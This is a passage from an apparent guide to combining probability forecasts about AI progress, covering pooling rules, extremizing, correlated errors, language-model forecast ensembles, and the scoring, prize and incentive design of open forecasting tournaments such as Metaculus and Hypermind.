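The mean of the five forecasts is 33% and the median is 20%. A trimmed mean is the average after dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts. Dropping the 5% and the 90% gives a trimmed mean of 23%.

Other rules use odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25. The five forecasts have odds of about 0.053, 0.11, 0.25, 0.67 and 9. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.39, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.39/1.39, or 28%.

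Averaging log odds gives the same answer. The log odds of a forecast p are L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)) converts them back to a probability. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and the scale stretches towards the ends, so going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. The five forecasts have log odds of −2.94, −2.20, −1.39, −0.41 and 2.20. Their average is −0.95, which converts to 28%.

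An organiser who trusts some forecasters more can take a weighted average of the log odds. Extremizing multiplies the average by a factor greater than 1, which moves the aggregate away from 50%. For example, a factor of 1.5 changes average log odds of −0.95 (28%) to −1.42 (19%).

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 33% |
| Median | Middle forecast | 20% |
| Trimmed mean | Mean without the lowest and highest | 23% |
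| Geometric mean of odds | L = (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n | 28% |
| Weighted log odds (double weight on the 90% forecast) | L = w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ, with weights that sum to 1 | 40% |
| Extremized log odds | L = 1.5 × (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n | 19% |

The rules differ most in how they treat a forecaster who is nearly certain. If the fifth person says 99.9% instead of 90%, the median stays at 20% and the mean rises only from 33% to 35%, but the geometric mean of odds jumps from 28% to 50%. That jump is an improvement if the fifth person has very strong evidence, but not if they made a typing error. If they say 100%, the geometric mean of odds is 100% whatever the other four think, so an organiser who uses log odds should first limit forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%.

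### Why averaging helps

Averaging works because of an identity that holds for any set of forecasts. Let m be the mean forecast and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)².

The left side is the Brier score of the mean forecast. The right side is the forecasters' average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. The identity applies this rule to the errors pᵢ − y, which have the same variance as the forecasts because y is the same for everyone.

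In the example, if the AI fails the test, the five people's Brier scores average 0.205 and the mean forecast scores 0.109. If it passes, their scores average 0.545 and the mean forecast scores 0.449. Either way, the mean forecast's score is lower (better) by 0.096, which is the variance of the five forecasts. The best forecaster still beats the mean, scoring 0.0025 if the AI fails and 0.01 if it passes, but nobody knows beforehand which of the five that will be.

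The average of the log odds has a similar guarantee under the log score. For these five forecasts, it beats their average log score by 0.31 whether or not the AI passes. The median has no such guarantee. If the AI passes, the median's Brier score is 0.64, worse than the five forecasters' average.

Disagreement among forecasters is useful when it comes from people who are about as accurate as the rest and make different mistakes. Adding people who pick numbers at random would increase the variance term in the identity, but it would also increase the average error, usually by more.

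### Errors that forecasters share

How much a larger crowd helps depends on how similar the mistakes are. Suppose that n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, with variance s², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that their errors are identical. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

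(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²)/n² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Only the second part shrinks as the crowd grows. The table shows the typical error of the average, in percentage points, if each person alone is typically off by 20.

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 11.1 | 15.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 15.5 |

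If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a crowd of any size is no better than three or four people whose errors are independent. Increasing the crowd from 10 to 100 people reduces the typical error from 12.2 points to 11.1. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 would have a typical error of 8.7 points.

Averaging forecasts does not remove a misjudgement of AI that the forecasters share. AI Digest's respondents and the forecasters on Metaculus gave nearly the same forecast for AI companies' revenue in 2025, and both were too low by almost half. An organiser can reduce the correlation between forecasters' errors by recruiting people who use different sources. The organiser can also check resolved questions to see whether everyone tended to miss in the same direction.

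### Matching the rule to the evidence

The best way to combine two people's forecasts, such as 30% and 80%, depends on why they disagree. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked out when each common pooling rule gives the correct probability, and confirmed the results in simulations with two sources.

Averaging is correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one of them will apply. Suppose a benchmark has an old version and a new one, and the organiser is equally likely to use either. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of a high score on the old version, and another gives an 80% chance on the new one. The probability of a high score is then 55%, the average of the two.

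Multiplying odds is correct when forecasters have independent evidence about the same case and started from the same prior, the probability they would have given without that evidence. Evidence is independent if, once you know the outcome, knowing one person's evidence doesn't help you predict the other's. If the prior is 50% and two people each reach 80% from independent evidence, each has odds of 4. Multiplying these gives odds of 16, or 94%. Any average would be 80%, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts.

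If the prior is not 50%, the calculation has to count it only once:

combined odds = prior odds × (odds₁/prior odds) × … × (oddsₙ/prior odds).

The combined probability can depend heavily on the prior. If the five people in the opening example had independent evidence and a prior of 50%, the combined probability would be 0.9%. With a prior of 20%, it would be 69%, because the person who said 90% would then have very strong evidence and the person who said 5% only moderate evidence.

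The geometric mean of odds is correct when two people have the same evidence, since two forecasts of 80% should then combine to 80%. It is also correct when they have independent evidence and a prior of 50%, if each is so overconfident that their log odds are twice what they should be. Multiplying their odds gives twice the average log odds, and correcting for the overconfidence halves this back to the average.

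For forecasts of 30% and 80%, averaging gives 55%, taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 57%, and multiplying the odds gives 63%. All three are above 50%, so an organiser who counts only how often an aggregate is on the right side of 50% can't tell them apart. However, someone who would act only above 60% would act only on the 63% forecast. Tammet and colleagues therefore compared the rules using the log score and decisions with different costs.

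The example of two people who independently reach 80% also shows that an average of well-calibrated forecasts can be badly calibrated. Each person is right to say 80% on their own evidence, but when both say it, the event happens 94% of the time. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) studies when an organiser can build an aggregate that is guaranteed to be calibrated. In its example, three situations are equally likely. One expert cannot tell the first two apart and says 30% in both, then 70% in the third. The other says 10% in the first but cannot tell the last two apart and says 60% in both. The forecasts are 30% and 60% only in the second situation. The probability there is 50%, because the first two situations average 30% and the probability in the first is 10%. The mean of the two forecasts would be 45%.

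To use this method, an organiser has to know how likely each situation is and what each expert would say in it. A hospital might learn this from years of records, but it is much harder to learn for AI, where the situations keep changing.

### The case for extremizing

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), co-written by both leaders of the Good Judgment Project, gives the standard arguments for extremizing. The first is that random errors near the ends of the probability scale pull the mean towards 50%. If the evidence supports 95%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 5 points but too low by as much as 95. Suppose five people with this evidence say 99%, 97%, 95%, 90% and 70%. The mean is 90%, but the median is 95% and the geometric mean of odds is 94%, so those two rules need little or no correction for this problem.

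The second argument is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Someone who knows they are missing information should stay closer to 50% than someone who knows everything the group knows. The aggregate combines the whole group's evidence, so it should be farther from 50% than a typical member's forecast. This applies to every kind of average, including the median.

The evidence for extremizing comes mainly from geopolitics. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derives a rule based on log odds with one adjustable number. In a test on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, the rule beat several widely used ones. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner and colleagues, 2014) compares recalibrating forecasts before averaging them with recalibrating afterwards. Recalibrating a forecast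 means replacing it with the frequency that past experience suggests, such as treating 90% as 75% if events given 90% have happened 75% of the time. Among the simpler methods, the best was to recalibrate the individual forecasts and then average their log odds. This gave a Brier score 26.7% better than the simple mean's and did better on 86% of the problems. A version that also allowed for differences between individuals improved the Brier score by 28.2%.

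Extremizing usually moves the aggregate away from 50%, but *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that it should move away from the prior. These can be opposite directions. The geometric mean of odds in the opening example is 28%, and extremizing it away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 gives 19%. If the prior was 20%, however, the group's evidence raised the probability, and extremizing away from 20% by the same factor gives 33%. Many questions about AI ask whether something unprecedented will happen within a few months, so the prior is often well below 50%, and the usual formula may move the aggregate in the wrong direction.

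### The case against extremizing

Extremizing is a mistake if the forecasters have the same evidence. Suppose five people all say 80%. If they started at 50% and each has independent evidence, the combined probability is 99.9%. If they have all read the same article and nothing else, the combined probability is still 80%, and extremizing by 1.5 would raise it to 89%. The right amount of extremizing depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which cannot be determined from the forecasts alone.

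The overlap is probably large on AI questions, since many forecasters follow the same news. On a platform that displays its aggregate, later forecasters can also use it as evidence. If the group leans too far one way, extremizing makes the error larger. For example, if shared pessimism leads the group to give 20% to an event whose true probability is 40%, extremizing by 1.5 lowers the aggregate to 11%.

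Individual overconfidence is another reason to be careful about extremizing. A group of cautious forecasters with separate evidence needs a large extremizing factor. Overconfident forecasters need a smaller one, and if they also share their evidence, the factor should be below 1, which moves the aggregate towards 50%.

Critics also distrust the choice of factor. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* describes it as an extra degree of freedom and a reason for scepticism. An organiser who tries ten factors on old questions and reports the best one will make extremizing look better than it is. Satopää and colleagues considered their rule robust to this problem because it has only one number to fit, but a number fitted to geopolitics may not suit AI. A reasonable test is to fit the factor on one set of resolved AI questions and score the result on a later set. Until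 an organiser has done this, the unextremized aggregate is safer to publish.

### What a rule can guarantee

An organiser may know nothing about how the forecasters' evidence is related. Research on robust aggregation looks for rules that perform as well as possible in the worst case. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, measured a rule's regret, the amount by which its expected Brier score exceeds that of an ideal aggregator who sees all the evidence and knows how to interpret it. They considered two forecasters who interpret their own evidence correctly and an organiser who doesn't know the prior.

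If the two forecasters have independent evidence, a suitably weighted sum of their log odds has a regret of at most 0.0255, and no rule can guarantee less than about 0.0234. The earlier rules tested all had a worst-case regret above 0.03. So a simple formula is close to the best possible for independent evidence, even if the organiser knows little else.

If the forecasters' evidence can be related in any way, the lowest regret an organiser can guarantee is 0.25, which they can achieve by ignoring the forecasts and always saying 50%. For example, suppose an event happens only if two hidden coins match, and each of two forecasters has seen a different coin. Both correctly say 50%, though anyone who had seen both coins would know the answer. The organiser receives the same pair of forecasts every time, so no formula can use them to tell whether the coins match.

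The computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden studied the many cases between these. They assumed, roughly, that forecasts are substitutes, meaning that each additional person's information adds less the more the organiser already knows. This rules out the coins, where the second observation is worthless alone but settles the answer once the first is known. They proved that under this assumption averaging does substantially better than trusting a forecaster picked at random. If the organiser also knows the prior, moving the average away from it by a fixed factor gives an even better guarantee. This result supports extremizing in theory, but only away from a known prior.

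### Combining forecasts of quantities

There are two ways to average numerical forecasts, and they can give very different results. Suppose two people forecast a benchmark score with bell curves centred on 40 and 80, each with a standard deviation of 5. Their 80% ranges run from about 34 to 46 and from about 74 to 86.

The organiser can average the distributions by averaging the probabilities that the two people give to each possible score. The combined distribution has one peak at 40 and another at 80. Its 80% range runs from 36 to 84, but it gives only about a 2% chance to a score between 50 and 70.

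The organiser can instead average the quantiles, which means averaging the two people's 10th percentiles, then doing the same for every other percentile. The result is a single bell curve centred on 60, as narrow as the originals, with an 80% range from 54 to 66 and a 95% chance of a score between 50 and 70.

| | Averaged distributions | Averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 60 | 60 |
| 80% range | 36 to 84 | 54 to 66 |
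| Chance of a score above 50 | 51% | 98% |
| Log score if the result is 40 | −3.2 | −10.5 |
| Log score if the result is 60 | −10.5 | −2.5 |

Averaging distributions makes sense if one of two forecasters is probably right and the other wrong. They might disagree about whether a company will release its new model before the deadline, with a score of 80 if it does and 40 if it does not. Averaging their quantiles would center the forecast near 60, a score neither of them expects. Averaging quantiles makes sense if both are estimating the same thing with errors that tend to cancel, as when one extrapolates from a trend that is too slow and the other from one that is too fast.

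Averaged distributions are wider because their variance includes the disagreement between forecasters. In the example, each person's distribution has a variance of 25, and the difference between their centres adds 400. The extra width is useful if the forecasters are overconfident, but it makes the aggregate underconfident if they are well calibrated and their errors cancel. Averaging distributions also keeps the answers to related questions consistent. One person gives a 2% chance of a score above 50 and the other gives nearly 100%, and the averaged distribution gives the mean of the two.

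A median of medians, which AI Digest uses, doesn't show how much respondents disagree. If half of the respondents expect 20 and the other half expect 60, the median is 40, just as it would be if everyone expected 40. An organiser who publishes the median should also publish the spread of the individual answers.

### Recency and the Community Prediction

Forecasts go out of date, so platforms where people can answer at any time need to give old ones less weight. To compute the Community Prediction, Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. On a yes-or-no question, the Community Prediction is the weighted median, the point at which half of the total weight is on lower forecasts and half on higher ones.

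With five forecasts, the weights are about 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 9.4, so the newest has 32% of the total weight and the oldest has 9%. If the five people in the opening example had answered in descending order, from 90% down to 5%, the weighted median would be 10%. If they had answered in ascending order, it would be 40%. The ordinary median is 20% in both cases. With 100 forecasts, the newest 12 have about half the total weight.

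This rule responds quickly when many people change their minds after a major announcement, and a single extreme forecast has little effect. But the weight depends on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If nobody has answered since an important model was released, the Community Prediction is out of date however much weight the newest forecast has. A person who updates often also usually has more weight than an equally good forecaster who answered once.

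Metaculus users can withdraw a forecast they no longer want to maintain. In the site's example, which leaves out recency weighting, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the Community Prediction becomes 50%, halfway between the other two forecasts. The withdrawal changes the Community Prediction only for later days. Metaculus excludes bots from its aggregates by default.

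When a question has several options, the median forecasts for those options may not add up to 100%. If three people divide their probability among options A, B and C as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each option is 30%, and the three medians add up to 90%. On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus rescales the medians so that they add up to 100%. It does not do this for groups of separate yes-or-no questions, even if only one of them can resolve Yes. For quantities, it averages the forecasters' distributions, with the same weighting by recency.

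A prediction market needs no such formula, because trading produces a single price.

### Weighting by track record

Intuitively, better forecasters should get more weight. If one forecaster knows everything that another knows and more, the organiser should ignore the second, who adds nothing. Chen and colleagues show that an organiser who knows how each person's forecasts are usually distributed can tell which of the two is better informed, because that person's forecasts are more spread out, and can then follow that person with no regret.

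In practice, the gains have been small. Metaculus used to compute a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better records and extremized the result. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. In a discussion of the forum post *exploring metaculus community predictions*, the scores for all questions were 0.122 and 0.127 respectively. The gap could be larger in some categories, including AI. Metaculus retired the more complicated aggregate in November 2024.

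The gain may be small because luck has a large effect on track records. Forecasters on the site can also see the Community Prediction on most open questions, which brings their answers closer together and leaves less for the weights to improve.

The best weights depend on how correlated the forecasters' errors are, as well as on how accurate each forecaster is. Suppose one forecaster typically misses by 10 points, another typically misses by 15, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. An equal average typically misses by 10.5 points, which is worse than the first forecaster alone. Putting about 80% of the weight on the first forecaster and 20% on the second reduces the typical error to 9.6. If the correlation were above two-thirds, giving the second forecaster any positive weight would make the combined forecast worse than the first forecaster alone.

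### How many forecasters to include

Metaculus's contests for forecasting bots provide some of the clearest evidence on how a crowd's size affects its accuracy, because the organisers can combine the same bots into teams of any size and score each team on the same questions. They take the median of a team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions and average the distributions for quantities. They choose a team by ranking the bots on one set of questions, then compare the team with ten professional human forecasters on another set, so bots that were lucky on the first set gain no advantage on the second.

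In the summer 2026 contest, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 head-to-head against the professionals, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). On a yes-or-no question, a score of −12.08 corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did, such as 71% instead of 80%. A score of −0.26 corresponds to giving it about 0.3% less.

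In the spring contest, covered in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, so most of the benefit of combining came from adding the second bot. The four-bot team did best, but the differences among these small teams were well within the range of chance. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots.

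Larger teams did worse because each new bot was weaker than the ones already included, and the median weights all bots equally. The bots' errors were probably correlated too. In spring, more than 60 of the 173 bots were Metaculus's own, which used different language models but the same prompt and mostly the same kind of news search. A hundred weak bots with similar errors can move the median even if the ten best bots don't share those errors.

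The best number of people to average depends on how quickly skill declines down the ranking and how different the forecasters are, so these results do not show that ten is right for people. If everyone's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of five people who typically miss by 14 points will miss by about 9, while the average of 200 people who typically miss by 20 will miss by 11. Cost also matters. A commenter on *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared hiring five very good forecasters at $200 an hour with hiring 200 anonymous people who work for very little, and had never seen good data on the best trade-off for a fixed budget.

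### Combining weaker language models

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker language models could match the best one, which may be expensive or unavailable. They took forecasts from 70 models on ForecastBench and sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they identified the model with the best Brier score, then combined the forecasts of every possible pair of the other models, 1,121 pairs in all.

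Their most successful method was a weighted sum of the two probabilities. They chose the weights that worked best on half of the questions and scored the result on the other half. The weights did not have to add up to 1, so the method could also correct for a pair whose forecasts were generally too high or too low.

| Rule | Pairs at least as good as the group's best model | Pairs better than or equal to both members |
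|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of probabilities, fitted weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Weighted sum of log odds, fitted weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple mean | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 61.5% |

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair with fitted weights matched or beat the best model, but the researchers identified these pairs by checking their scores on the test questions. For someone who has to choose a pair in advance, the more useful figures are the 28% and the 65% of pairs that came within 5% of the best model's Brier score. Almost every pair beat its own members, so combining forecasts is worthwhile even when it doesn't produce the best one available.

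The test also favoured the fitted weights because the researchers split the questions at random. Both halves therefore covered the same period, and closely related questions could fall in both. In practice, an organiser has to fit the weights on past questions and use them on future ones, when the models and the world may have changed.

Adding more models helped little. The number of groups in which some combination matched the best model rose from 11 to 12 with three models and fell back to 11 with four or five. This fits the pattern in the bot contests, although here the researchers could give each model its own weight.

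Related work suggests that the choice of models matters more than their number. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Aitchison and others, which found that the most advanced models' forecasts can be highly correlated and that somewhat weaker but more distinctive models can improve a combined forecast considerably. They also cite Douven's 2026 study of fifteen language models, in which aggregation rules fitted to past data outperformed both the individual models and the classical formulas. Disagreement among the models was an important source of the improvement, as the variance identity would suggest.

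The gains varied by subject. Fitted weights worked particularly well on finance questions, where the best individual models had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, so there was plenty of room for improvement. On politics questions, the best models scored between 0.075 and 0.111 and were harder for pairs of weaker models to match.

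## Running an open tournament

A tournament's rules for ranking and prizes affect the forecasts people submit, and therefore the aggregate. Anyone who registers can enter an open tournament, so the organiser cannot select careful forecasters and has to rely on the rules to reward careful forecasting.

### From launch to payout

An organiser can release all the questions on the first day or a few at a time. *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live* describes a weekly schedule for the Metaculus Cup, a general tournament on current events. Staff announce about four questions each Friday and open them on Monday, which gives forecasters a weekend to prepare and to point out unclear wording.

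Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens, by default for two or three days but for weeks on some tournament questions. The site introduced this period because forecasters could win too much prize money by copying the crowd. Metaculus later calculated that a program that copied the Community Prediction on every question in its Trade Signal Tournament would have finished first and won about 15% of the prize pool without contributing any information. If its owner had shared it with ten friends, together they would have won most of the money.

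A program could enter 50% while the crowd's forecast is hidden, then copy that forecast once it is visible. In Metaculus's preliminary analysis of two tournaments, hiding the crowd's forecast for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have put this program in the bottom half. Hiding it the whole time would prevent copying, but the public could not use the forecast while it still mattered.

Participants revise their forecasts as news arrives and use the comments under each question to share evidence and ask how the rules apply. A clarification in a comment is easy to miss. In the discussion of *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, a reader asked whether a score of 84.3% on the MATH benchmark counted, because GPT-4 had achieved it by running code. Someone replied that a comment on a Metaculus question in early 2022 had ruled out calculators, but that a later question might have left out the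 restriction. The organiser should copy every clarification into the question text, with a date.

If a question turns out to be unanswerable, the organiser can annul it, and nobody receives a score. Metaculus has the final say on every resolution in its tournaments. It may correct a mistake after announcing the winners, but it does not normally change the prizes.

Metaculus ranks participants by adding up their peer scores, which measure how far each person's log score beats the average of the others'. An unanswered question counts as 0. The organiser can reduce the weight of closely related questions so that one surprise does not decide the tournament. Each person's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total, and people with negative totals get nothing. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with 30 questions and a $1,000 pool.

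| Forecaster | Total peer score | Total squared | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, excellent | +1,200 | 1,440,000 | $762 |
| B, as good as A but joined halfway | +600 | 360,000 | $190 |
| C, good | +300 | 90,000 | $48 |
| D, bad | −600 | – | $0 |
| E, very bad | −1,500 | – | $0 |

Since June 2025 the site has not paid prizes below $50, so C's $48 would now go to A and B. Winners have to prove their identity and send a tax form, and they lose the prize if they do not respond in time.

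In March 2024, Metaculus began making prizes proportional to the square of a forecaster's total score. Its previous formula used an exponential, and in some tournaments a single user won more than 90% of the pool, which discouraged people who fell behind early. Making prizes proportional to the total score would have given everyone a very small share. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain applied several formulas to past tournaments. On average, the old formula gave 41% of the pool to the winner and 61% to the top ten, while the square gave them 21% and 73%.

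### Ranking by total or by average

Ranking forecasters by total score rewards them for answering many questions, while using the average rewards them for choosing questions carefully. The table compares three invented forecasters. The last column shows their scores under a rule that Metaculus uses for some of its medals, which adds imaginary questions with a score of 0 until each forecaster has at least 40 questions.

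| Forecaster | Questions answered | Peer score on each | Total | Average | Average, filled up to 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100 | +10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Selective | 20 | +30 | 600 | 30 | 15 |
| Lucky | 4 | +60 | 240 | 60 | 6 |

Each column of the table has a different winner. When Metaculus first tried ranking users by their average peer score, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. The staff then required at least 30 questions, and all the leaders had answered between 30 and 40. To remove the sharp cut-off, the staff instead gave users with fewer than 40 questions a score of zero on each missing one.

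If the ranking uses total scores, forecasters should answer every question on which they expect to beat the other participants' average. If it uses average scores, they should skip questions they expect to lower their own average, just as with average Brier scores. Joining a question late can also lower an average. Someone who usually scores +20 and forecasts just as well on a question they join halfway through gets only +10 for it, because they earn the +20 for half of the time. Metaculus considered giving such a question half the weight, which would keep the forecaster's average at +20.

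Five very easy questions would add about 500 points to a forecaster's total baseline score but would not affect their total peer score.

### How a prize can undo an honest scoring rule

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. Suppose ten people all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and whoever scores best on that one question wins the whole prize. If all ten report 60%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of winning. If one of them instead reports nearly 100%, that person wins whenever the event happens. Their chance of winning rises to 60%, even though their expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to about 0.40.

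The others can respond by changing their own reports. If one person reports 100% and a second reports 0%, the second wins 40% of the time, and the eight who still report 60% never win. The group could settle with six people at 100% and four at 0%. Each then wins 10% of the time, and nobody can do better by switching. The mean of the ten reports is still 60%, but the median is 100%, and nobody has reported what they believe.

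This can happen even when forecasters hold different beliefs. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) consider two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster instead reports anything above 90%, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They found that these forecasters typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%, and showed how someone using the forecasts could correct for this.

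At least one tournament winner has said that he chose his forecasts to place well. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 edition of a yearly contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Non-monetary prizes can also make rank matter more than score, as Witkowski and colleagues point out that superforecaster status did in the Good Judgment Project.

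Exaggeration does not always make the aggregate less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts, for much the same reason that extremizing can help. But an organiser who plans to extremize, or to publish individual forecasts, needs honest reports.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask many questions. Suppose the ten people face 20 independent questions and believe each event has a 60% chance of happening. Nine of them report 60% every time, and the tenth always reports the same higher number. Under the Brier score, the tenth person beats the others if the share of events that happen is closer to that number than to 60%. Someone who always says 100% needs at least 17 events to happen, which has a 1.6% chance. Someone who always says 65% needs at least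 13, which has a 42% chance. A long list of questions makes wild exaggeration unlikely to win, but evenly matched rivals can still improve their chances by exaggerating slightly.

Another remedy is to divide the money among many people according to their scores. Metaculus does this using squared total scores, and describes the method as "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. This is because a gamble on one question matters less to someone with a large total. Suppose everyone thinks the event in the final question has a 60% chance, and one person considers reporting 80% while the rest report 60%. That person would gain about 29 points if the event happened and lose about 69 if it did not. If they already had 1,000 points, the gamble would reduce their expected squared total by about 2%. If they had only 50, the gamble would raise it from 2,500 to about 3,700, because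 finishing below zero is no worse than finishing at zero. The $50 minimum similarly tempts people who are just short of it to gamble.

Removing the incentive completely requires an element of chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its single winner by a fixed formula can always give people a strict reason to be honest. They propose a lottery in which each of n forecasters wins with probability

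(1 + own score − average score of the others)/n,

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. These probabilities always add up to 1. In the example with ten people who believe 60%, reporting 60% gives a 10% chance of winning, and reporting 100% reduces it to 8.4%.

However, skill hardly affects a single draw. If the two forecasters who said 80% and 90% entered this lottery and the event happened, the one who said 90% would have only a 51.5% chance of winning. For contests with many questions, the researchers suggest holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This version guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question would not change anyone's forecast on another, which is rarely true of questions about AI.

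Using the lotteries also requires far more questions. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that the number of questions needed to find the best of n forecasters grows in proportion to log n in an ordinary contest with honest entrants, and up to n log n with the lotteries. If the field grew from 10 people to 1,000, the number would triple in the ordinary contest, while the upper limit with the lotteries would increase 300-fold. As far as Srinivasan and colleagues know, nobody has used the lotteries in a meaningful competition.

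Researchers have proposed a scoring method that doesn't use a lottery. The organiser compares each forecast with an estimate of the event's true probability, calculated from the other participants' forecasts, with more weight on those that proved accurate. Suppose an event had a 5% chance but happened anyway. A forecaster who said 6% would score very badly under an ordinary rule, but well under this method if the estimate were 4%. On real forecasting data, scores from this method predicted people's results on other questions better than ordinary scores did. The researchers could not prove that the method makes honesty the best strategy. It also seems risky for AI questions, because if nearly everyone underestimates progress, the estimate may be too low as well, and the few people who were right would get less credit.

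### Extra accounts, speed and dropouts

In a contest with one prize and one question, a person with two accounts could forecast 100% from one and 0% from the other and be sure of a winning entry. When many people share the prizes, two accounts with the same good forecasts would collect two shares. Metaculus therefore allows one entry per person and disqualifies anyone who enters twice. By default it also bars bots from prizes, though people may use AI tools if the final forecasts reflect their own decisions. That condition is hard to enforce, because organizers can't tell from a probability how someone arrived at it.

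Time-averaged scores encourage people to answer new questions quickly and to react first to news. Suppose a model release raises the chance of an event from 40% to 95%, and one participant updates a day before everyone else. If the event happens, the early update earns about 9 extra points on a ten-day question and 1 on a hundred-day question. Fast updates are useful to readers, but Metaculus concedes that people with good judgement and little time may score badly. It has suggested ranking people instead by their spot scores at the end of the hidden period or when 10% of a question's time has passed.

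People who stop taking part leave outdated forecasts, which hurt their own scores and give easy points to everyone who keeps theirs current. An organiser can reduce this by sending reminders, making forecasts expire, or collecting all forecasts on one date.

Contests on AI also attract insiders. In the discussion of *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, a participant in one of the early contests wrote that they had skipped the question about the MMLU benchmark because they had known GPT-4's score months before the public. One reader replied that a prediction market should welcome inside information. Another objected that employees and testers have promised to keep such results secret. The organiser should set a rule on inside information before the contest begins.

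### Hypermind's benchmark questions

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid the platform Hypermind to collect forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per question. The table shows the first year's results.

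| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. On MATH, AI had almost reached 52%, the score the crowd expected for 2025. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high.

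The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the crowd's forecast would have been too high instead of far too low. But the timing does not excuse the forecast, because the crowd had given very little probability to a score near 50% at any time that summer.

Low pay may have reduced forecasters' effort, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution they could enter. These explanations are incomplete. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record that faced no such limit, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

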